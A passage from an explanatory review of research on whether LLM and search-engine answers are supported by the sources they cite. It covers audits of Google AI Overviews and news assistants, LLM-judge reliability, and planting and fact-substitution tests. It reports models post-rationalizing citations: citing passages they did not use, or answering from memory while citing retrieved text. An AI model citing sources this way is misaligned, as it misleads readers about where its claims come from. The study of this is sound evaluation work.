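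PaLM could use about 2,000 tokens of context. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested models with up to 200,000, so a conversation and a web page now usually fit together. But models invent more answers when the input is longer. In Roig's tests, the lowest rate of invented answers was 1.19% with 32,000 tokens of documents, but every model exceeded 10% with 200,000.

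### Does a higher temperature weaken grounding?

The PaLM results and the arithmetic of sampling both suggest that fluent writing reduces grounding. An experiment in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) supports this for LLaMA2-7B, a small model from Meta. On *Wizard of Wikipedia*, greedy decoding scored 31.5 on an automatic measure of support. Nucleus sampling, which draws at random from only the most probable tokens, scored 25.3, but its wording was more varied, with a diversity score of 44.6 against 40.3 for greedy decoding.

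Beam search, however, beat greedy decoding on both measures, scoring 42.8 for support and 41.9 for diversity. It keeps several partial replies under consideration and picks a probable whole reply instead of choosing the best token at each step. Greedy decoding therefore gave up variety without achieving the best available grounding. Yang and colleagues also designed a decoding method that improved both scores on this test.

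Roig's much larger study gives less reason to worry about temperature. It covered 35 open-weight models, each run eight times at each of four temperatures. Roig used templates to generate the documents from a database of invented facts, so the correct answers were known in advance and no human or AI judge had to score the models' answers. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases. But when asked about people or things that were not in the documents, most models made up fewer answers at higher temperatures.

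Roig's result is compatible with the arithmetic. Greedy decoding helps when the most probable token is right. If the most probable opening begins an invented answer, greedy decoding produces it every time, while sampling sometimes starts a refusal instead. Temperature 0 also made some models up to 48 times as likely to repeat themselves endlessly as they were at temperature 1.

The choice of model affected accuracy far more than temperature did. For six models that Roig examined closely at the shortest context length, temperature shifted overall accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst of the 35 models was 72 points. Smaller tests also suggest that temperature has little effect. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' similarity scores changed by only 0.01 or 0.02 between temperatures 0 and 1, although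 one score for Falcon-7B, an older model, dropped from 0.60 to 0.47. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents. Without safeguards, the average number of detected problems was 2.48 at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1, but the counts varied so much between documents that the drop may be due to chance.

### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to four products in public use: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The queries ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators rated how fluent and how useful each answer seemed, on scales from 1 to 5, and then checked the citations. Only 51.5% of sentences had full support from their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

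In the table, the last column gives BLEU, a measure of shared wording, between the supported sentences and the passages that support them.

| | Fluency | Perceived usefulness | Citation precision | Citation coverage | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 |
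| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 |

Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest ratings for fluency and usefulness, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest ratings. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived usefulness, and they think copying from sources explains it. One exam question asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources, so its citations were accurate but the answer wasn't very useful.

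The engines' answers were least fluent on questions that required figures from a table, such as how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child. If the pages contained only related facts, the engines tended to string them together awkwardly.

The averages in the table reproduce the correlation of −0.96, so it rests on only four points. The differences in usefulness are also small, at most 0.28 on a five-point scale. Copying explains Bing Chat's result well but the others' less well, because YouChat shared more wording with its sources than perplexity.ai did and still had lower precision. Coverage doesn't follow the pattern either, since perplexity.ai's answers had the highest coverage and ranked second for usefulness. The four companies also used different models, search systems and rules for when to answer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of style.

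### From quotation to free writing

Worledge and colleagues came closer to isolating it in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. They built five systems that answer from the same quotations, each with more freedom than the last in how it uses them. One test question is whether the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* have directors from the same country.

1. An extractive output is a list of passages from the sources. The reader has to find the directors and their nationalities.
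2. A quoted answer joins word-for-word quotations with a few linking words. It gives four quotations, two about the films and two about the directors, without stating a conclusion.
3. A paraphrased answer puts the same information into new words, again without a conclusion.
4. An entailed answer may leave things out and draw conclusions, as long as the quotations support everything in it. It begins "No" and explains that one director is Argentine and the other British.
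5. An abstractive answer may also add claims that have no source. It could mention another film that the model remembers by one of the directors.

GPT-4 wrote the quoted answer from the retrieved passages, then rewrote it into the three freer versions without seeing the passages again. Worledge and colleagues added two more systems for comparison. In one, GPT-4 answered without documents and Google's Vertex software looked for sources afterwards. The other was Google's Gemini, with the citations from its "Double-check response" feature, collected in August and September 2024.

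Thirty-one annotators judged answers to 480 questions. The questions were divided equally among Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain things to a third-grader, questions that combine several facts, and requests for medical advice. The annotators rated fluency and perceived usefulness from 1 to 3, checked every citation, and timed how long it took to decide whether the citations fully supported a sentence.

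Fluency and usefulness rose as the model was given more freedom. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by more than 200% between the list of passages and GPT-4 with Vertex. An average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise by that much, so they may have rescaled the ratings, and the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Much of the gain came before the model could add anything of its own. Where quoted answers missed the top rating, the paraphrased version reached it for fluency in 91.4% of cases, and the entailed version reached it for usefulness in 89.6%.

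Whether paraphrasing helped depended on the question. It didn't help with questions that combine several facts, because readers wanted the conclusion. It helped the third-graders by replacing words like "bicameral". Medical answers mainly needed shortening, which paraphrasing doesn't do.

The cost in support was modest until the model could add unsourced claims. Worledge and colleagues' analysis of failures gives these figures:

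| | Average words | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 9.7% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 11.3% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 14.8% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 23.8% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 56.5% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 83.2% |

Among sentences that need a source, coverage was 43.4% for GPT-4 with Vertex and 15.0% for Gemini. Most of their failures were sentences with no citation, which a reader can at least see. In paraphrased and entailed answers, the usual failure was a citation that supported only part of its sentence.

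Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% for the five systems that started from quotations, even in their abstractive answers, and was clearly lower for the other two, GPT-4 and Vertex. In hand-checked samples of quoted answers, 3 of 1,383 citations failed, all because the quotation misrepresented its source. For GPT-4 and Vertex, 34 of 193 failed, mostly because the cited page shared keywords with the sentence without supporting it.

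Gemini's answers were about as fluent and useful as the entailed ones, but their coverage was more than 80% lower. If fluent writing caused most of the loss in coverage, the two systems should have had similar coverage. The order in which a system does its work seems to matter more, though Gemini also had to respond quickly to ordinary users, and the experimental systems were too slow for that.

Freedom to depart from quotation had a larger effect on checking time. Rewording a quotation added more than 40% to the time annotators needed per sentence, and sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took up to three times as long as quoted ones. More citations per sentence partly explain this, but Gemini had only one per cited sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than those of the experimental systems. Unsupported sentences don't explain the increase either, since the time also rose when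 Worledge and colleagues counted only fully supported sentences. A reader can find a quotation in the source by matching the words, but has to compare meanings to check a paraphrase.

Worledge and colleagues say that the citations in their five systems are both corroborative and contributive, meaning that the sources support the text and also helped produce it. This claim is convincing for the quoted answers, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage exactly by chance (though it may have memorized a famous one). It is less certain for the freer answers. The rewriting model saw only the quotations, but another prompt then matched each finished sentence with the quotations that supported it. This procedure narrows the possible sources to a handful but doesn't show which of them, if any, led to a particular sentence.

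One question in the study was who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*. The quoted answer described the role and the Emmy it won but left out the actress's name. The abstractive answer included her name, Elaine Stritch, which Worledge and colleagues attribute to GPT-4's parametric memory. The retrieved passages also contained her name, so a citation to them could have supported a fact that the model had remembered.

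### What the scores measure

Copying affects many of these results because automatic checkers give copied text higher scores. Chawla and colleagues point out that a system can maximize its NLI score just by repeating all the evidence. They also trained models to plan a reply before writing it. Plans tuned to the automatic scores did better on those scores but worse with human judges than plans that were not tuned to them. When freer text scores lower on grounding, the drop can therefore be partly due to sharing fewer words with the source.

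Even an exact quotation can mislead if the words weren't presented as fact in the source. In one of the failures that Worledge and colleagues found, the quoted answer was that property is a legal right in India "but not a Fundamental Right". The source was an exam page that listed this statement for students to judge true or false.

Studies define "fluency" even less consistently. In the PaLM experiments it meant making sense in a conversation, so a well-written reply to the wrong question would score badly. Liu and colleagues asked whether an answer was "fluent and cohesive". Worledge and colleagues told annotators to look for misprints, incoherent sentences and abrupt transitions, so a bare list of passages would almost inevitably score low. Yang and colleagues measured variety of wording. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) tells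 its AI judge to ignore false or unsupported claims when rating fluency. This keeps the fluency rating separate from grounding, whereas a human who notices a false claim may mark the writing down for it.

Perceived usefulness isn't accuracy either. Worledge and colleagues note that their annotators may not have had the knowledge to check an answer, so a confident but invented answer could get the highest rating. Votes from real users have the same weakness. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models with web search. They used AI to check the citations in a smaller sample, where irrelevant citations correlated positively with users' preference almost as strongly as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). This is only a correlation, but it suggests that irrelevant citations can make an answer seem better without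 improving its grounding.

### Newer models

Recent papers disagree about whether there is still a trade-off between fluency and grounding, partly because they study different things. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that forces the model to extract evidence word for word, and calls the loss of fluency "practically non-existent". However, its fluency scores largely measure similarity to other texts, so a clumsy answer can score well.

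*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) suggests that some of the conflict comes from the format of citations. Across four models, citation quality was worst when the model had to cite individual sentences and usually best when it cited paragraphs. Moving to the best level improved citation quality by 18–59% and changed the correctness of the answers by only −2.3% to +4.4%. Better citation scores don't guarantee easier checking, because a reader may still have to search a whole paragraph for the relevant sentence.

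Training a model to cite can also make its answers less correct. *C²-Cite* reports this effect from fine-tuning on texts with citations, compared with fine-tuning on the same texts without them. The paper suggests that the citation markers may disrupt the flow of meaning or make training focus too much on citing and too little on content. Its own method, which gives the markers information about the documents they refer to, largely avoided the drop in correctness.

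Among research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that the providers whose models cited most had less accurate citations. OpenAI's models scored between 39% and 59% on a factual check of their citations, while Claude Opus 4.5, which cited more selectively, scored 77%. Like the 2023 comparison of four search engines, this one covers a few companies' products that differ in many ways. It also measures the quantity of citations, not fluency.

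The trade-off between fluency and grounding has probably shrunk, but none of these papers repeats the earlier human evaluations with current models, so the size of the change is unknown. Answers in 2023 already averaged 4.48 out of 5 for fluency, and the entailed answers of 2024 were both highly rated and well supported, even though they came from a model that is now old. A system that has good sources and uses them from the start seems to lose little grounding by writing fluently. Grounding is harder to reconcile with completeness than with fluency when readers want information that the sources don't contain.

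Some of the remaining errors have a simpler cause, which is that the model never opened the page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) finds that current models with web search often answer from the short previews in the search results. Citations were unfaithful, by the paper's definition, in 6.4% of those cases, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened a page and cited it. Harder questions may account for part of the gap, but a preview gives a model little text to base its answer on, however fluently it writes.

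## How often do cited sources support the text?

The search engines of 2023 and Gemini in 2024 left many sentences without full support, but the companies have since replaced those models. Audits from 2025 and 2026 still find many unsupported claims, at rates from about a tenth to well over half.

Part of the spread comes from whether auditors count single claims or whole answers. A whole answer fails if even one of its claims lacks support. If 90% of claims have support and the failures are independent, an answer with ten claims is fully supported $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the time.

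### Search and news

Google shows AI Overviews, generated summaries with links, above its search results. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of the overviews that the startup Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi's software entered questions from SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 hard factual questions with known answers, and saved each overview with the exact passages it linked to. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the passages supported each claim.

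In early 2026, when Google used Gemini 3 for the overviews, 91% of 1,609 overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Of their 4,876 claims, 67% had support. Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and could compare the two models on 158 queries:

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
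| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

So the answers became more accurate while their links became less reliable. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the New York Times article, mistakenly gives 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. They are shares of all 158 queries. Among correct answers, the figures are 42% and 60%.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Errors in the answer key would distort only the accuracy figures, since the support figures don't depend on it. The difference from real searches is more serious, because obscure facts may be harder to source than ordinary ones. Oumi also compared claims only with the linked passages, so a claim with support elsewhere on the page counted as unsupported. The rate of support from whole pages is probably higher than 67%. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative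 Engines* (2026) reports that another 2026 study, by Xu and colleagues, classified only about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In late May and early June 2025, journalists asked the free versions of four assistants 30 questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", and evaluated 2,709 answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

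Besides unsupported claims, these rates include answers without any sources, which also counted as a significant problem. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a statement about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" in an answer with five links, none of them to CBC. The journalists may have encouraged such statements by starting each question with a request to use their own organization's material where possible. They may also have applied different standards, since the share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% at one broadcaster to 51% at another.

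The assistants have changed since then. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a newer audit of six chatbots, but the audit measured the accuracy of their answers about emerging news, not whether their links supported those answers.

### Medical answers and research reports

The best-known figures for medicine come from SourceCheckup, which a Stanford-led team published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. The team checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* reports that between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, 55% of responses were fully supported. Several of the other models had no web search and could only produce references from memory, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how current search products perform.

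Specialized systems can do better. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up drug information in regulatory records and peer-reviewed papers. It scored 0.887 out of 1 for whether its citations supported its answers, about 0.06 ahead of the next-best system. The same team designed the system and the benchmark, which may have raised the system's score.

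Results for research agents are harder to reconcile. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues audited search products and research agents on eight measures, using a language model as the judge. Particle's *Audit Finds AI Search Frequently Makes Unsupported Claims* puts the rate of unsupported material over 303 queries at about 23% for Bing Chat, 31% for You.com and Perplexity's ordinary search, 47% for GPT-4.5, and 97.5% for Perplexity's research agent.

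Research agents score much better on other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Like citation precision, that score covers only claims with a link. This may explain part of the gap, but the 97.5% figure is so extreme that the auditing software may also have failed to read some of the agent's sources. The best system scored 65% for citation quality on DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity.

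### How citations go wrong

ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the broadcasters plausible links to pages that don't exist, sometimes on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers might think it had quietly removed articles on polarizing topics. But a link that doesn't work isn't necessarily invented. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a study in which researchers couldn't collect text from 27.1% of the cited addresses because the pages were inaccessible, removed or not text.

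More often, the page exists and is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim. The Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports and got a detailed answer with two sources, neither of which contained many of the numbers. Google's overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened in May 1986. One of the overview's three links led to a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photos of a visit, with no opening date. Perplexity treated missing information as evidence when it found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't given one.

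A claim can also go further than its source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims and the quotations offered for them, separates such overstatements from claims that the quotation doesn't address. One type of overstatement extends a finding about a subgroup to everyone. Another turns an association into a cause. For example, a source might report that people who sleep badly have more headaches, and the model might write that bad sleep causes headaches. If a claim both overstates the quotation and adds something new, the study records only the overstatement, so its counts of overstatements and additions depend partly on this rule.

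Sometimes the source contradicts the text. According to Google's overview, there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but the overview linked to the organization's own list of inductees, which includes him. Many checkers give contradicting and irrelevant sources the same verdict, although a contradiction is a worse error and one that a reader can correct by following the link. Researchers could test checkers on this difference with the 7,905 sentence pairs in *eTracer* (2026), which people labelled as supporting or contradicting.

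### Evidence about the wrong thing

A citation can also lead to a real document whose evidence is about someone or something else. ChatGPT told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair". The cited article correctly attributes the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister.

In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), from the medical AI company Lunit, studied clinical RAG systems that answer a question about one drug with evidence about another, an error that could lead to the wrong treatment. Under the conditions most likely to provoke it, the 13 models they tested made this error 8% to 87% of the time. Models with extra medical training reached 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that specialization makes the problem worse.

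The rate was much lower in a deployed system, at 7.8% across 740 drug-disease pairs and 13.6% for recently approved drugs. The rate may be higher for new drugs because there is less evidence about them to retrieve. Cleaning up the documents is not enough to prevent these failures. When the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents, the models stopped attributing evidence to the wrong drug but still made things up, which accounted for all the remaining failures.

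Caruzzo and colleagues point out that such an answer can pass every automated check, since each claim comes from a real document. It shouldn't pass the "According to P" test of Rashkin and colleagues, because the document doesn't contain that claim about the drug in question. A checker could miss the error if it receives a claim without its subject, such as "The drug halved the number of relapses." Human annotators avoid this by first restoring the full proposition. Caruzzo and colleagues' own check tests whether the evidence applies to the drug in the question. It caught 98.7% of the cases, and 97.0% of the answers it flagged were real cases.

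Retrieved documents are only one cause of such mix-ups. *What's in a Name?* (2026) describes what models wrote about drugs invented for the study. Two annotators examined 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real and traced information in 79% of them to existing drugs. The model had often treated the invented name as another name for a real drug.

### How far to trust automatic scores

Most of these rates depend on a model's verdicts. Gao and colleagues compared their NLI checker with human annotators, but newer audits mostly use large language models as judges and often report how well two of them agree. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

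$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If two judges each approve 85% of citations at random, they will still agree 74.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues' two judges had a kappa of 0.88, which would mean they agreed on about 97% of citations if they had those approval rates. But two models can make the same mistakes, so a high kappa doesn't show that either agrees with a person.

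A check against human verdicts can correct an average rate. Suppose a judge approves a share $t$ of supported claims and a share $f$ of unsupported ones. If it approves a share $m$ of all claims, the true support rate is

$$s = \frac{m - f}{t - f}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a measured rate of 67% would become 71%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of $t$ and $f$. Webb reports a hand check of 25 overviews that found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At three claims per overview, the check covered about 75 claims, too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent. All 25 overviews were accurate, so the check doesn't show how well the judge performs on inaccurate ones.

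Long sources can distort the scores even if the judge is good. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares ordinary RAG with answers from wiki pages that a model compiled from the source PDFs. In the first round of scoring, the software cut off part of the evidence for 128 of the 132 cited RAG claims and for none of the wiki's claims. The wiki also had a subtler advantage because the judge compared its claims with the compiled pages, so a claim could pass even if the page misreported the original PDF.

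An audit's results also depend on how it splits answers into claims. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 split the answers into 466 claims and GPT-5.4 scored them. If a source covers only sleep, the sentence "Cycling improves sleep and mood" fails as a single claim but scores 50% when split into two. Splitting can also remove the context that shows which drug or person a claim is about.

Evaluators of research reports must also decide what to check. *ReportBench* (2025) uses a model to find every statement with an explicit link and match it to its source. According to the annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a sentence's citation may be in an earlier paragraph or a list at the end, and the writing model may draw on a plan, short notes from other models, or the titles in a list of web addresses. If a note misreports a page, a report that matches the note exactly can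 still be wrong about the page. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that no current benchmark checks every step from the claim, through the citation and passage, to the reliability of the source.

Reliability matters because a claim can be false even when a source supports it. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example "aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". A badly chosen passage could support this claim, although aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in these children. The system therefore also checks claims against databases of medical knowledge.

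### What full support would leave unknown

Even a perfect support rate wouldn't show whether the models had used the sources. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that frontier models without special constraints generally wrote scientific answers closer to the reference answers. Based on its diagnostics, the paper attributed the better scores to what the models had learned in training rather than to the retrieved text.

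Outsiders often can't tell which text the model had in its input. Webb calls this the biggest methodological problem in Oumi's study, because Google may have given Gemini other parts of the cited pages, or pages the overview didn't list. A longer list of sources doesn't solve this problem. Perplexity put 19 links under an answer to NRK about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them in the text. The other 16 may or may not have influenced the answer.

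## Did the model use the source it cites?

Outsiders can't rerun Perplexity's answer about the Myanmar earthquake with one of its 19 pages removed. Researchers who run a model themselves control its whole input, so they can alter a passage, repeat the question and see what changes. They look at the citation in a planting test and at the answer in value substitution. They can also ask the model which document mattered and compare its reply with what happens when they remove each document.

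### Planting words from an answer

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. For each of 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, they gave the model five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens. Cohere's prompt has the model predict which passages are relevant, predict which ones it will cite, write an answer without citations, and then write an answer with them. The model has therefore already written an answer when it starts to cite. In 522 answers, it cited fewer passages than it had predicted it would.

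The planting test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it names Carl Weathers and cites two passages.
2. The researchers copy the cited words, "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them. In this example, the passage is about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the same question with the altered passage in its input.
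4. If the same words appear in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model cites the altered passage for them.

In the example, the model named Weathers again and cited the original two passages and the one about Nixon. A speech by Nixon is not evidence of who acted in *Rocky*, and the model had given the same answer before anyone added Weathers's name to that passage.

The researchers planted words in passages from unrelated questions, in passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and in passages it had cited for a different statement.

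| Where the words went | Tests | Same words in the new answer | Altered passage cited for them | Share of answers with the same words | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited passage | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Passage cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

Wallat and colleagues report the rates in the second-to-last column. They reasonably discard the answers in which the words did not recur, because those answers have no citation to compare, but this makes the rates higher than they would be over all tests.

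The large gap between random and relevant passages suggests that the model does more than match words. A passage that a search found for the same question shares its topic. A passage about the cast of *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" comes fairly close to supporting the claim, and a careless human might cite it too.

To check whether the altered passages lacked the claim, the researchers took the cases in which the model had cited one and gave it only that passage. The model produced the original words in 14% to 21% of these cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when they gave it all the passages it had originally cited. So most altered passages were probably not enough to produce the answer. The second figure is strangely low, though, for passages the model had cited as its sources. Wallat and colleagues suggest that small changes to the input make the answers unstable, and that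 some of the original citations may also have been unfaithful.

The test also assumes that the planted words don't affect how the model reaches its answer. They might, since a name at the end of a passage can act as a hint. The researchers acknowledge this and say that checking it would require examining the model's internal states.

Even if the assumption holds, the test measures how a model chooses its citations, not where its answers come from. A model that takes "Carl Weathers" from a passage and then chooses a citation by matching words would fail the planting test, although most of its ordinary citations would lead to the passage it used. Another model might recall the name from parametric memory and then carefully pick a passage that states the claim. It would pass, although every one of its citations would be a post-rationalization. Passing the test is therefore no reason to trust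 a model's citations as a record of what it used, though failing is a reason to doubt them.

### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Command R+ could add the altered passage to its existing citations, but their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so Qwen had to replace its original citation to cite the altered passage. They planted the four consecutive words from the sentence that had the most characters.

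One question is who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model names Heath Ledger and cites a passage from his Wikipedia article that mentions the role. The researchers then add "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman episode in which the Joker appears. The model gives almost the same answer but now cites the summary, even though the passage about Ledger is still in its input.

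A change like this means little unless we know how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each planted input with the same input without the planted words:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the second term is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input, and with greedy decoding the model then repeats its original answer, which doesn't cite that passage for the sentence. With random sampling, the citation could change by chance, and the researchers would have to measure how often it does. For a passage from an unrelated question, inserting the passage itself changes the input, so the researchers ran 7,625 controls. The models cited the inserted passage in only 17 of them.

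The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites. Suppose an answer's first sentence cites passage 1 and its second cites passage 2. Someone plants words from the first sentence in passage 2, reruns the model and finds passage 2 among the citations. Counting every citation in the answer would make the planted words appear to have worked, although the original answer already cited passage 2. The control rate for these passages is 100%, because the researchers chose them for being cited.

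On this loose count, Qwen cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. The attributable rate, which accounts for the control, is negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points, because altering the input sometimes made the model drop a citation it would otherwise have kept. Without the control, the loose count would have suggested widespread post-rationalization.

Planting still had an effect when Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence that the words came from. The control rate was then almost zero, and the attributable rate was between 10.6 and 19.7 points. The 100% control rate doesn't invalidate Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55%, because they also looked for the citation at the same statement, but it does invalidate any similar figure that counts citations anywhere in the answer.

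Khan and Bhuyan also object to discarding answers in which the planted words don't recur. When nothing was planted, the four words still recurred in 60% to 74% of answers because the model had written them before. Khan and Bhuyan keep every case and use word overlap to find the sentence in the new answer that corresponds to the old one.

### Training on correct answers

The main results are for retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited. The table also includes three search agents, which other teams trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model produces many answers, software compares each final answer with a reference, and the model's weights are adjusted to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

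| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

For the original model, planting four words moved about one citation in seven on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and about one in eleven on QAMPARI. All three datasets use Wikipedia. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences explains the lower rate. On 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document, so some citations moved only to another part of the same article.

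The agents showed no clear improvement over the model they came from. Only one of the twelve comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, and in that one R-Search was three points worse on RAGTruth. In most cases the study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

One would expect this from the training, because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward for its answer. R-Search also rewards steps in the search, but nothing in its training checks the link between a sentence and its citation.

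Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents five fixed passages and did not let them search. The comparison is fair because every model had the same evidence, but it doesn't show how the agents cite when they choose their own pages. The format was also unfamiliar to the agents, which may be why they often declined to answer. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. If it skipped the questions that are hardest to cite for, its rate looks better than it should.

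The researchers raise a more basic objection themselves. The prompt tells the model to use only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the answer, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following the instruction. This is a weak defence in the Ledger example, because the fragment breaks off before naming the role and so doesn't answer the question, while another passage does. But nobody has checked by hand how many of the other moved citations could be defended this way. The researchers also always put the words at the end of the passage, so part of the effect may come from that placement.

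### Replacing a fact with a false one

*Cited but Unused* tests whether a model used its sources by changing the content of the passages and checking the model's answer rather than its citation. The researchers find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and ask the question again. They conclude that the model relied on the passages if it now gives the false number, and on parametric memory if it keeps the original. They discard answers that contain neither number. They also exclude questions that contain the original number, because the model could copy it from the question.

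One question asks who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages date the film to 1952, but the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still dates it to 1977 while citing three of them. When asked when Apple made the first iPhone, the same model follows the edited passages and gives an absurd date, 29 June 1967.

The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that need longer answers.

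| Model (billions of parameters) | Claims from memory | Rate | Memory-based claims with a citation | Other claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

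Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, although most of the evidence comes from the smallest and largest models. A plausible reason is that larger models remember more facts and so can rely more on memory. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size and higher than that of the largest Qwen.

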